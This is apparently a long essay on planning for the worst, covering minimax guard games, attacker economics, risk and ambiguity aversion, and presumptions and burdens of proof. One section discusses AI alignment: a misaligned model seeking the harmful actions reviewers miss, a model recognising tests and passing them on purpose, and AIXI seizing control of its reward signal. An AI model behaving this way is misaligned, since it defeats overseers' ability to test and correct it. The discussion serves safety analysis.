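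Several cautious premises can also combine to make a plan much more cautious than anyone intended. Suppose Bratman's planner has $280,000 to spend and five contractors, each of whom quotes between $40,000 and $60,000. The job would cost $300,000 at the top estimates, so the planner splits it in two. If every figure in each range is equally likely and the five costs are independent, the chance that the total will exceed $280,000 is only 1 in 120, and the planner's caution looks excessive. But if the costs rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on the price of materials, the chance is 1 in 5, and the caution looks quite sensible.

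The firm's threat model combines its premises about the laptop, the office traffic and the undiscovered flaw. If each premise independently had a 10 per cent chance of coming true in a given year, the chance of all three would be 0.1 per cent, well below the 0.8 per cent at which the $20,000 barrier starts to pay for itself. But the engineers can't simply multiply the probabilities, because the events aren't independent. A thief who has taken over a clerk's laptop will go on to tamper with the office traffic and look for a flaw in a server.

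## Planning for the worst when an opponent chooses

A thief who has taken over a clerk's laptop chooses what to try next. The payroll firm's engineers have to allow for this in their estimates, because an event that would rarely happen by chance can become almost certain when someone is trying to cause it.

### Searching for the unlocked door

If a building has ten doors and one is unlocked, a lost visitor who tries one at random has a 10 per cent chance of getting in. A burglar who tries each door in turn always gets in, after 5.5 attempts on average. Locking nine of the ten doors therefore keeps out most lost visitors but only delays a burglar.

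The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A program that takes in a thousand bytes at a time has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the code may be able to construct one. The FFmpeg flaw, which no ordinary video would trigger, was a real case.

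Searching doesn't always work. A thief who gets 100 guesses at a random 40-bit password has about one chance in 11 billion of guessing it, however determined. So the engineers need to know how easily an attacker can search, as well as how rare the flaw is.

Defenders often underestimate how easily an attacker can switch to another attack when one is blocked. In *Security Mindset*, a tester with more than twenty years' experience describes visiting one organization every year and reporting the same flaw in its web forms each time. The developers would write filters to block the specific attack in the latest report, but the tester always found another that got past them. Changing how the site displayed user input would have removed the flaw.

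### One guard and two assets

Suppose the firm has two stores of data. A theft from the larger would cost it $6 million, and a theft from the smaller would cost it $3 million. The firm has one guard, who can watch only one store a night. The thief attacks one store and gets nothing if the guard is there.

It may seem most cautious to guard the larger store every night. But a thief who learns of this will go to the smaller one, and the firm will lose 3. It can do better by choosing at random. If it guards the larger store with probability *p*, an attack on the larger store costs it 6(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the smaller costs 3*p*. The thief will choose whichever is higher, so the firm should make them equal:

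6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

Both attacks then cost the firm 2 on average, and any other value of *p* gives the thief something better.

| Chance of guarding the larger store | Average loss if the thief attacks the larger | Average loss if the thief attacks the smaller | Loss to a thief who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
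| 4/5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

This is minimax reasoning, which means choosing the plan whose worst result is the least bad. The worst result is the loss from the opponent's most harmful response to that plan, which may not be the largest loss anyone can think of. A firm that thinks only about losing 6 will guard the larger store every night and lose 3, when it could have held its average loss to 2.

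The thief can also guarantee an average of 2 by attacking the smaller store two-thirds of the time. The two guarantees match because this is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. They always match in such games if both sides may choose at random, a result known as the minimax theorem. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that, as a consequence, committing to the best random strategy in advance neither helps nor hurts. The firm could therefore publish its odds, just as Kerckhoffs would have let the enemy have the cipher machine.

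The firm must keep each night's choice secret. If the thief can see where the guard is and goes to the other store, the two-thirds plan loses an average of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4, which is worse than losing 3 by guarding the larger store every night. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the general point that randomizing can help only if the attacker responds to the odds and not to the current draw.

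Thieves don't usually gain exactly what their victims lose, although *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) notes that many models of security, including some in practical use, assume that they do. Suppose the thief could sell the larger store's contents for only 2 and the smaller store's for 3. If the firm guards the larger store slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, the thief will prefer the smaller one, and the firm's average loss falls to about 1.2. But if the thief actually wants to do as much damage as possible, the average loss under the same plan is nearly 3.6. The average loss under the two-thirds plan is 2 whatever the thief wants, so it is a sensible choice for a firm that knows little about its enemies.

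Now suppose the danger is a burst pipe instead of a thief, and the guard can deal with it if present. Ninety per cent of bursts happen over the smaller store. The firm should then guard the smaller store every night, for an average loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The two-thirds plan still has an average loss of 2, wherever the pipe bursts, so using the plan meant for a thief would more than triple the firm's average loss.

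The firm may not know which danger it faces. Let *q* be its credence that the danger is a thief who knows its plan. Guarding the smaller store every night has an expected loss of 0.6(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, which exceeds the two-thirds plan's expected loss of 2 when *q* is above about 0.26. The firm should use the two-thirds plan above that figure and guard the smaller store every night below it. So the evidential norm still applies to engineers who use minimax reasoning. They need evidence that they have an opponent, even if they don't need to know what the opponent will do.

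### Attacks that never come

The thief in this game attacks every night at no cost. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio have argued that real attackers have costs, and that these costs explain why so many easy attacks never happen. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley begins by supposing that two billion people are online and two million are criminals. Each criminal would then have a thousand potential victims, so the people online couldn't all face an attacker who was willing to try everything.

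A criminal who wants money has to earn more from the average attack, including failed ones, than it costs. The costs include finding the right victims and turning access into cash. A stolen bank password, for example, is worth much less than the balance of the account, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers they discover.

Finding victims can be a criminal's hardest task. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The criminal must then find a visible sign that is about 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500 times as common among profitable victims as among other people. Herley compares this with mammograms, where a positive result is only about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. He concludes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

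Evidence for this comes from industrial equipment. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 internet-connected control devices over four years. The number of such devices kept growing and their owners were not installing fixes, but the large-scale attacks researchers had predicted for nearly a decade "have yet to materialise".

The thief's costs also change the guard game. If each attack costs the thief more than 2, neither store is worth attacking under the two-thirds plan, and the expected loss falls from 2 to zero. If an attack costs more than 3, guarding the larger store every night is enough, and above 6 the firm needs no guard. A firm whose threat model leaves out the attacker's costs may therefore pay for defences it doesn't need.

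The payroll firm can't take much comfort from this. It holds 60,000 people's bank details in one place, so a criminal can easily tell that it's worth attacking. Herley's argument also covers only attackers who want money, not spies or vandals. And he thinks everyone has to defend against attacks that cost little more to send to a million people than to a thousand, such as fraudulent emails.

Costs can also fall. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for the value of an attack:

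value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a program has 10,000 users and a criminal could make $5 from each. If a human expert charges $200,000 to find a flaw and write the exploit, the criminal would lose $150,000 and won't bother. If a language model can do the work for $2,000, the criminal makes $48,000. Language models could also read each victim's files to work out what that person would pay most to protect, which used to take too much human labour to be worthwhile. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues still thought models were less capable than human experts at finding flaws, but the discoveries of 2026 have made that judgement out of date. A firm that has been safe because attacking it was unprofitable should check whether that is still true.

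### Caution without an opponent

People may have reasons to plan pessimistically even for things that don't choose anything, such as pipes and the weather. The American philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes disliking risk from disliking unknown probabilities.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, imagines a trip to the beach that is worth 2 if the day is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, its average value is 4. The trip can also be described as a certain 2, plus a 0.8 chance of 1 more and a 0.4 chance of another 3, which gives the same average. A *risk-avoidant* person cares more about the worse outcomes, so they give the extra gains less weight than their probabilities. If they count the 0.8 as 0.64 and the 0.4 as 0.16, the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12 to them.

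Someone who is *ambiguity-averse* dislikes not knowing the probabilities. If the forecasters disagree, the average value of the trip might be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.7. The most averse person uses 3.3. Someone less averse might give 4.7 a quarter of the weight and 3.3 the rest, and get 3.65.

Either ambiguity aversion or risk avoidance can lead the payroll firm to buy more protection. The $200,000 measure that would halve a $5 million loss is worth buying only if the yearly chance of a break-in is above 8 per cent. Engineers who can say only that the chance is between 1 and 20 per cent, and who are as ambiguity-averse as possible, will use 20 per cent and buy the measure. Engineers who know that the chance is 5 per cent might also buy it if they are risk-avoidant. With the squared probabilities used as weights in the beach example, the 0.95 chance of a year without a break-in counts as about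 0.90, which leaves nearly 0.10 for the break-in, more than the 8 per cent needed.

If a large survey narrowed the range to between 4 and 6 per cent, the ambiguity-averse engineers would no longer want the measure, but the risk-avoidant ones still would. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should guard against serious harms before they have proof of them. Risk-avoidance seems the more natural reason here too. If the firm wants extra protection because a theft would hurt 60,000 people, it still has that reason once it knows exactly how likely the theft is.

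Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with critics that nobody has successfully defended ambiguity aversion as rational, and proposes that people aim for robust choices instead. The $20,000 barrier is robust in at least one sense, since it pays for itself at every figure from 1 to 20 per cent.

A risk-avoidant engineer should still report a credence of 0.05. The firm needs neither risk avoidance nor ambiguity aversion to justify the two-thirds plan against a thief. That plan gives the lowest average loss because the thief will go wherever the firm is weakest. Someone who had no idea where the pipes would burst, and who was as ambiguity-averse as possible, would choose the same plan against burst pipes, but only by acting as if the pipes would burst wherever the firm is weakest.

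### Answering "that's far-fetched"

People who plan for the worst often hear that their scenario is far-fetched. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that the right answer depends on why they are planning for it, and that people in his field often confuse the reasons. He gives a separate answer for each of five:

1. An opponent is searching for weaknesses. The planner can agree that the harmful action is a very unusual one and still expect it, because the opponent is looking for actions like that. The critic has to show that there is no opponent, or that the opponent couldn't find such an action.
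2. Most of the possibilities are bad, even though nobody is choosing among them. The planner should then deny that the scenario is far-fetched, and the two should argue about what the real proportions are.
3. The planner wants a solution that works everywhere. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening, because a cipher that survives this will also work in easier conditions. The planner can admit that the assumption is unlikely, as long as it doesn't make the problem impossible.
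4. Effort makes the most difference in the bad scenarios. The planner agrees that things will probably go better than this but wants to work where the work matters most.
5. There are many small dangers. The planner agrees that this one probably won't happen, but it may still be worth preventing along with a hundred others like it. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent.

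Shlegeris's argument about effort assumes that the chance of success, *P*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people make progress on a problem. The slope of that curve is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1 or 99 per cent. A little progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the middle of the curve as at either of those extremes, so someone who thinks failure unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than expected. If failure seems very likely, the same reasoning is an argument against planning for the worst, because progress matters more in scenarios that are *better* than expected.

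Shlegeris includes a suggestion from Mary Phuong, who reduces the list to two questions: when should people believe that things will go badly, and when should they focus on cases where things do? This is close to the distinction between belief and acceptance. Anyone who says that an opponent exists, or that most possibilities are bad, is making a factual claim and needs evidence for it, while a cryptographer who assumes an eavesdropper is only accepting a premise.

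Confusing the two can be expensive. A cipher that hides messages from every eavesdropper takes about as much computing as one that hides them from a few, so cryptographers can be very pessimistic. The payroll firm, however, has to pay for each extra barrier. If an engineer defends a $400,000 barrier by saying that good designs should work in every situation, the finance director can reasonably ask how likely the firm is to face the situation that the barrier guards against.

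### Whether training an AI is like facing an attacker

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers need the security mindset. In the MIRI dialogue he distinguishes it from "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file of users' passwords, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys in seven places would not be much better than hiding two, because an attacker who can read two of them can probably read the rest. Someone with the security mindset stores the passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can easily reverse, so they no longer have to assume that the file stays secret.

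Yudkowsky applies this to how fast an AI system might improve itself. Someone told him that a system was unlikely to gain abilities overnight, with nobody watching. He replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The developers could measure the improvement and have the system stop after a set amount until a programmer has checked it. This is good engineering if the measurement works and the pause causes little disruption, whether or not anyone expects sudden improvement. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the security mindset matters most for very new kinds of systems, where engineers can't copy methods others have already tested.

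Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objects that training a model is not like facing an attacker. If a computer defence blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks hardly any. But developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better. If a training method produces a model with good values 99 per cent of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to make the method fail. Pope agrees that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could be an adversary, but he wants developers to concentrate on not creating one.

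Shlegeris had made much the same distinction more than a year earlier, and admitted that he had been getting it wrong until just before he wrote. During training, the risk depends on how common bad models are, not on whether any could exist. If half the models that training might produce were safe, the developers would have about an even chance of getting a safe one. Once a misaligned model is running, though, blocking most of its harmful options achieves little, because it can look for the ones that remain.

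Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a misaligned model, and reviewers would catch 99 per cent of the harmful actions it might take. If a misaligned model chose a harmful action at random, the chance of harm from a training run would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If it could work out which action the reviewers would miss, the chance would be close to one in a hundred. The worst-case assumption raises the chance that reviewers miss a misaligned model's harmful action from 0.01 to 1, but it gives no reason to change the chance that a training run produces a misaligned model.

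Pope's critics reply that training can exploit a mistake without any wish to do harm. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* gives the example of the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations came to eat more of their own eggs and larvae, rather than breeding less as one might have expected. Selection favored cannibalism because it lowered the count, even though evolution wasn't working against Wade.

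The essay then argues that developers always rely on assumptions, for example that their training data teach only good behaviour. A more capable learner does no harm if the assumptions are true, but if one is false, it is more likely to discover and use whatever the assumption was supposed to rule out. Suppose developers reward a model for writing good programs and penalize it for every security flaw they notice. If it writes a program with a flaw they can't see, they give it full marks, which teaches it to write such flaws.

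Arbital's *AI safety mindset* accepts that "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary", but calls this a large "if". Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical design for an AI that maximizes a reward signal. Its inventor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and so could train it to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. AIXI would still be working as designed, since its only goal is to maximize reward. Hay found the problem by looking for the best way to get reward, much as an attacker looks for the best way into a network.

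These examples show that optimization can make a rare failure common even without an opponent, but they don't show how often this happens in training. One commenter on the essay doubted that the danger of a false assumption always comes from the system's intelligence. A nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without being intelligent, and an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it.

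I think Pope is right that training doesn't adapt to defeat developers, so they should estimate how often it goes wrong instead of assuming that it always will. His critics are right that this rate may depend on what developers reward, and that developers should search for loopholes before training starts. The rate may also be hard to estimate, because developers find out whether a model has good values mostly by testing it, and a misaligned model that recognizes the tests could pass them on purpose. Developers would then be estimating the rate that Pope's argument relies on with tests that have little power to detect misalignment.

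## Presumptions and the burden of proof

When tests are too weak to show how often training goes wrong, AI developers and their critics can each tell the other side to prove its case. The payroll firm is in a similar deadlock. Its finance director wants proof of a break-in before the firm pays for barriers, and its engineers don't want to go without barriers unless someone can prove that nobody will break in. Neither side can provide the proof the other wants, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

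### What a burden of proof consists of

Someone who carries a burden of proof must supply evidence or argument for a point, or lose the point. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, use a standard definition that specifies who carries the burden, which proposition they must establish, and how strong the proof must be. The payroll clerk who wants to open the database on Monday morning carries a burden of proof. The clerk must show that the request comes from the clerk, on one of the firm's laptops, and the evidence must reach a score of 0.8.

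Lawyers distinguish the *burden of production*, a duty to produce some evidence, from the *burden of persuasion*, a duty to persuade. In England, a defendant who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that it wasn't self-defence. The amount of proof required is a separate matter. The prosecution has to persuade the jury beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing over a debt only has to persuade the court that the claim is more likely true than not.

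A presumption is a proposition that people proceed on until someone gives sufficient reason against it. According to *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007), anyone who rejects a presumption normally has a burden of production, not of persuasion. Suppose the engineers presume that an old server is compromised, and the director shows that a technician wiped and rebuilt it last night. That defeats the presumption, though it doesn't prove that the server is clean. The engineers can still argue that the server is compromised, but now they need evidence.

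### Who should carry it

People often say that whoever asserts something must prove it, but they can mean different things by this, as Bodlović (2020) points out in *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*. Some put the burden on whoever speaks first, some on whoever challenges accepted opinion, and some on whoever makes a positive claim rather than a denial. The engineers spoke first when they asked for the barriers, and "someone will break in" is a positive claim. But the director also asserts something by saying that the firm is safe, and most security professionals would call that view unorthodox.

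Under another principle, the burden of proof falls on whoever can get the evidence more easily. Bodlović imagines two friends arguing over who bought the last round of drinks, when one has the receipt in his pocket. The quickest way to end the argument is to make him produce it. This principle explains why the clerk, who has the password and the laptop, has to prove who is making the request. It also explains why the engineers, who have the logs, have to report what they found in them. It can't settle the argument about the barriers, because nobody has evidence of next year's break-ins.

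Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop whose account most later writers start from, might have sided with the director. Godden and Walton quote his view that a presumption "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", whether or not it is probable. He recognized a presumption against change and another against restrictions. Both would count against the engineers, who want to change the network by adding restrictions. But Whately mostly relied on common sense to decide where a presumption lies, and the director and the engineers each think common sense supports them.

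The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected that nobody has the authority to impose a burden of proof outside institutions such as courts. In ordinary argument, he thought, one can only "request it as a favour". A firm is an institution, so its board can decide who has to prove what, but it still needs a reason for its decision.

### Ullmann-Margalit's rule

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out a general form for such decisions in 1983. Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, quotes her rule, which in substance is:

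> Given that *p*, proceed as if *q*, unless or until you have sufficient reason to believe that *q* is false.

For example, if nobody has heard from a person for seven years, a court proceeds as if the person is dead. Ullmann-Margalit describes such rules as concerned "not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". They apply only to people who have to make a decision that depends on whether the presumed fact is true. A court may have to divide the missing person's estate, but a neighbour with nothing to decide can say that nobody knows.

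The need to decide doesn't determine which way to presume, because different presumptions can each make a decision possible. If a married couple die in the same plane crash, a court may have to settle who died first, with no evidence either way. Lewiński (2017), in *Argumentation Theory Without Presumptions*, reports that Polish law presumes they died at the same moment, while English law presumes the younger survived the older.

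Ullmann-Margalit gives three kinds of grounds for choosing a presumption. The first is probability, as when people missing for seven years are presumed dead because most of them are. The second is a judgement about values, including which mistake would be worse. Courts presume defendants innocent because they think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The third kind is procedural, as when a rule simply lets people get on with a task. She holds that probability is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a presumption. Engel thinks this goes too far if it means that evidence has no role.

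Of her grounds, probability supports the engineers only modestly, because they put the yearly chance of a break-in at 5 per cent. The comparison of mistakes supports them strongly, since a needless barrier costs $20,000 a year and a theft costs $5 million. The procedural grounds show only that the firm needs some rule. Every mail server either has a route to the payroll database or doesn't, and a designer who leaves the route open is proceeding as if no attacker will use it.

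A later passage by Ullmann-Margalit, reposted as *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, suggests a way to test the choice. She says that defending a presumption in favour of having more knowledge before acting means defending the belief that it will give better results in the long run than the opposite presumption. On the invented figures, presuming a breach passes this test because the $20,000 barrier saves an average of $125,000 a year.

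### Umbrellas and intruders

Bodlović separates practical presumptions, which people adopt to avoid the greater harm, from cognitive presumptions, which they adopt as the most likely to be true. Suppose a couple must leave for an appointment before they can find out whether it will rain, and the forecast gives an even chance. Carrying an umbrella for nothing would be a small nuisance, but getting soaked could make them ill, so they proceed as if it will rain. This is a practical presumption because they adopt it to avoid getting soaked, without thinking rain is more likely than dry weather.

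Engel's title comes from a cognitive presumption. In 1871 the journalist Henry Morton Stanley was searching East Africa for the missing explorer David Livingstone. When he met an elderly white man in Ujiji, he said, "Dr Livingstone, I presume?" He presumed this because the man was very probably Livingstone, but he was ready to be corrected.

The same sort of news can affect the two kinds differently. Suppose the couple learn that the forecast was an April Fool's joke. If rain is about as common as dry weather at that time of year, they should still take the umbrella, because they are as uncertain as before. But if Stanley had learned that another elderly European lived in Ujiji, he would have lost most of his reason for presuming that the man he met was Livingstone.

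The firm has a presumption of each kind. When a client asks about its data, the engineers presume that nobody has stolen it, because the logs are clean. When they design the network, they presume that an attacker will get in. If they discover that the logging software stopped working in March, they should withdraw the assurance to the client, but they have no reason to change the design, because it never depended on the logs.

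Rain was as likely as not, but the engineers think a break-in this year is improbable. The director could fairly say that a 5 per cent chance isn't uncertainty in the same sense, and that, on the evidence, there will probably be no break-in. Practical presumptions can still go against the odds. Lewiński observes that courts convict many defendants without anyone concluding that the presumption of innocence is mistaken. The couple might sensibly take the umbrella even if rain were much less likely, just as the $20,000 barrier is worth building at any yearly chance of a break-in above 0.8 per cent.

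Engel finds it odd to say "I presume that *p*, but I do not believe it". It would have been odd from Stanley when he greeted Livingstone, but a judge can presume a defendant innocent while suspecting that he did it, and an engineer can presume an intruder when drawing a network diagram without believing that there is one.

### "Assume breach" as a presumption

In Ullmann-Margalit's form, the firm's practice becomes:

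> Because the firm keeps data worth stealing on machines that other people can reach, its engineers shall consider each machine in turn and design the network as if an attacker will control that machine at some time while the design is in use, unless or until they have sufficient reason to believe that no attacker will.

The assume-breach rule is for engineers designing a network, so it doesn't apply to the person who answers clients' questions or the accountant who sets aside money for losses. Engineers assume that an attacker controls each machine in turn, because assuming the attacker controls all of them at once would leave nothing to defend. The assumption covers the whole life of the design, so a search that finds no intruder today doesn't rebut it.

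There are several ways to overcome the presumption of breach. Someone may show that a particular machine is out of reach, as with a backup copy in another company's vault. The firm may hand its payroll records to a specialist and delete its own copies, so that it no longer holds the data that gave rise to the presumption. The director may also challenge the reasons for the rule by showing that the yearly chance of a break-in is below 0.8 per cent, so that the barrier isn't worth its price.

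The director could realistically do this, though it would take a lot of data. If 373 similar, independent firms all went a year without a break-in, that would be good evidence that the annual chance of one is below 0.8 per cent, because at that rate such a record would occur only about 5 per cent of the time. The director doesn't have to prove that the chance is zero, which would be impossible.

*On the strength of presumptions* describes a common view that a presumption is stronger the harder it is to prove the opposite, and accepts this view for practical presumptions. On this view, the firm can choose how strong to make its own presumption. It could require one convincing survey before dropping a barrier, or several. This raises the question of whether it could refuse to accept any evidence at all.

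### Can a presumption be beyond rebuttal?

Godden and Walton say that presumptions can by nature be defeated, and that the "irrebuttable" presumptions lawyers speak of are not presumptions in the usual legal sense. Their view fits the purpose of a presumption, which is to give the other side a burden of proof. Nobody can meet that burden if no evidence would count. If a board asked the director to prove the network safe but had privately decided to reject any proof, it would only be pretending to consider the evidence.

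The law sometimes uses presumptions that no evidence can rebut. In England, courts conclusively presume that a child under ten can't be guilty of a crime, so a prosecutor may not bring evidence that a particular nine-year-old understood what he was doing. Parliament might defend this rule on the same grounds that support ordinary presumptions: it is right about most nine-year-olds, it avoids the worse mistake of convicting a child who didn't understand, and it spares the courts from examining each child. Shannon's premise that the enemy knows the cipher system works similarly. Cryptographers are supposed to design as if it were true, even when they have excellent evidence that it isn't.

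Lewiński distinguishes the presumption that Smith is innocent from the rule that every defendant is innocent until proven guilty. The presumption ends if the court finds Smith guilty, but no amount of evidence against Smith counts against the rule, which only a change in the law could remove.

A premise that no fact about a particular case can rebut is better called a fixed rule. Having some fixed rules is fine, but calling one a presumption makes it look more open to evidence than it is. Someone also has to be able to challenge the rule itself. The firm could require every laptop to prove its identity, even laptops that are obviously safe, because arguing about exceptions would take more work than the checks. It should then state what would make the board drop the requirement, such as a trial in which the checks stopped none of the testers. Without such a condition, the rule would be as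 hard to remove as the "necessary" measures Herley complains about.

### Suspecting the network without suspecting the staff

The presumption of innocence may seem to forbid the engineers from assuming a breach, because their threat model includes a criminal group that has bribed or tricked one employee. If the firm presumes that its network is compromised, is it also presuming that its employees are thieves?

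A firm that assumes its network has been breached isn't presuming that any particular employee is responsible. Suppose the firm has 400 staff, a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year, and no reason to suspect one person more than another. Even on the very pessimistic assumption that every break-in is the work of exactly one employee, the chance that a given employee will be responsible for one that year is one in 8,000. Often the employee whose account an attacker uses has done nothing worse than click on a convincing email.

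The relative seriousness of the two mistakes is also different when the firm is judging people. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the firm thinks that dismissing an honest employee is ten times as bad as keeping a thief, it should dismiss someone only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with a threshold of 0.008 for the barrier. So an employer can presume an attack when designing a network and presume innocence when disciplining staff, in both cases to avoid the worse mistake.

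Cases are difficult when an alert points to one person. Suppose a clerk who usually opens 30 records a day opens 100. The firm may lock the account at once, since this delays the clerk by an hour and is easy to undo. Before it dismisses the clerk, it has to show that the clerk opened the records and did so for a dishonest purpose. The firm holds the logs, so making the clerk prove the opposite would be both unfair and inefficient.

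An employer who forgets this may start treating silence as guilt. Lewiński discusses the US Supreme Court's 1956 ruling against New York City, which had dismissed a college teacher, Harry Slochower. He had invoked his constitutional right not to answer a Senate committee's questions about past membership of the Communist Party, and the city dismissed him for it. The Court said the right would be "a hollow mockery" if people could treat its use as a confession or as conclusive proof of perjury. A firm that dismissed the clerk for refusing to hand over a personal phone would make much the same mistake.

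The checks can also become accusations if they apply only to some people. A firm that makes only its night cleaners prove their identity is presuming something about cleaners, and it needs evidence for that presumption. If everyone from the cleaners to the finance director has to do it, nobody has much reason to feel accused.

### Arguing from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. The firm's director argues this way in saying that there is no intruder because nobody has found one. An anxious engineer might make the same mistake in reply, saying that there is an intruder because nobody has shown the network to be clean.

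Logicians traditionally called this a fallacy, but sometimes it is perfectly good reasoning. A traveller who sees no train to Leeds on a complete list of tonight's departures can conclude that there isn't one. As with the firm's clean logs, failure to find something is evidence of its absence to the extent that the search would probably have found it. (This is also why the saying "you can't prove a negative" is mostly wrong. Anyone can prove that there is no elephant in the server room by looking.)

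The law on missing people shows how much the circumstances matter. According to Lewiński, Polish courts generally wait ten years before presuming that a missing person is dead, but only six months if the person disappeared in an air or sea disaster. A survivor of a plane crash would probably turn up or get in touch within weeks, whereas someone who walked out of the house may be alive and not want anyone to know.

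*Dialectical and heuristic arguments* (2010) describes presumptive reasoning as partly reasoning from ignorance. The two are similar because people act on a presumption when nobody has produced sufficient reason against it. But a practical presumption leads only to the conclusion that people should *proceed as if* something is true. If the board asks the director to show that the yearly chance of a break-in is below 0.8 per cent, and the director can't find enough data, the firm will build the barrier, even though the director's failure is no evidence that a thief is coming.

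A presumption that has stood for years is easy to mistake for one that has been tested. An engineer may tell the board that in five years nobody has refuted the assumption of a breach. That is evidence for the assumption only if people tried to refute it, using methods that would probably have worked if it were false.

### Burdens and practical proposals

Perhaps the firm shouldn't talk about burdens of proof at all. Kock (2007), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, argues that they belong to debates about whether something is true, while people deciding what to do are debating a proposal. In his example, a president proposes to invade another country. An invasion is neither true nor false, unlike the claim that the country has weapons of mass destruction.

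Kock criticizes Douglas Walton's view that a good argument for an action creates a presumption in its favour, which stands until an opponent answers the argument. Kock compares this to a switch that can only be on or off. An opponent can turn it off by asking whether the action has other consequences, and since every action does, no proposal could survive. Real decisions usually have good reasons on both sides. The barrier would slow down a thief, but would cost $20,000 a year and annoy the staff. Neither point refutes the other, and people may reasonably weigh them differently. Kock thinks the switch model does harm in politics, where debaters refuse to admit that an opponent's argument has any merit, as though that would mean accepting the whole proposal.

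Godden and Wells reply that people do hold each other to burdens when they discuss what to do. In their account, someone who recommends an option as the one to choose has to show that the group *should* take it, while someone who only proposes it for consideration has to show that the group *could*. If an engineer suggests that all the clients deliver their payroll data by hand, colleagues can fairly ask whether the contracts allow it, whether it would make the data any safer, and whether the clients could manage it. They can drop the idea if the engineer has no answers. Walton came to hold that there is no burden of proof in deliberation. Godden and Wells agree with him only that people often begin deliberating before anyone has a position to defend.

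Kock's objection is strong against any presumption in favour of building the barrier. The firm's rule, in Ullmann-Margalit's form, instead has the engineers presume something about attackers that is either true or false and that evidence can support or undermine. They still have to weigh the barrier's benefits against its price and nuisance. The director can therefore accept the presumption, agree that a $400,000 barrier would delay a thief, and vote against it because it costs too much. If the engineers reply that the director hasn't disproved a breach, they make the mistake Kock describes.

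Lewiński doubts that theories of argument need the idea of a presumption, since other concepts may serve all the same purposes, and he quotes the legal scholar Ronald Allen's conclusion that "there is no such thing as a presumption". For a single expensive decision, the firm could manage without one. It could state the probability of a break-in, the losses and the cost, and say who has to supply which figure. The presumption is more useful for the hundreds of small design decisions for which nobody will work out the figures.

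That convenience is risky because anyone can state a fear in Ullmann-Margalit's form, including the fear that the whole staff works for a foreign intelligence service. Engel answers that people may suppose anything, even that the moon is made of green cheese, but a presumption needs some connection to evidence. The engineers can point to the record of thefts and old flaws elsewhere. Someone who suspects the entire staff would have to produce comparable evidence before the director owed them a reply.

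## Telling serious possibilities from arbitrary fears

Anyone who suspects the whole staff of spying has to produce evidence, but it isn't clear how much. On the engineers' reasoning so far, the amount depends on how bad the feared outcome would be. That is awkward because a frightened person can always imagine a worse outcome.

A precaution pays when the probability of the loss is above *c*/(*rL*), its cost divided by the loss it would prevent, which came to 0.8 per cent for the $20,000 barrier. Now suppose someone claims that a theft from the payroll firm would bring down the banking system, at a cost of $5 trillion. If the barrier would halve that loss too, the threshold becomes

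20,000 / (0.5 × 5,000,000,000,000) = 0.000000008,

or eight in a billion. It is hard to be sure that even a very silly claim is less likely than that, and if the finance director is sure, the claimant can add some zeros to the loss.

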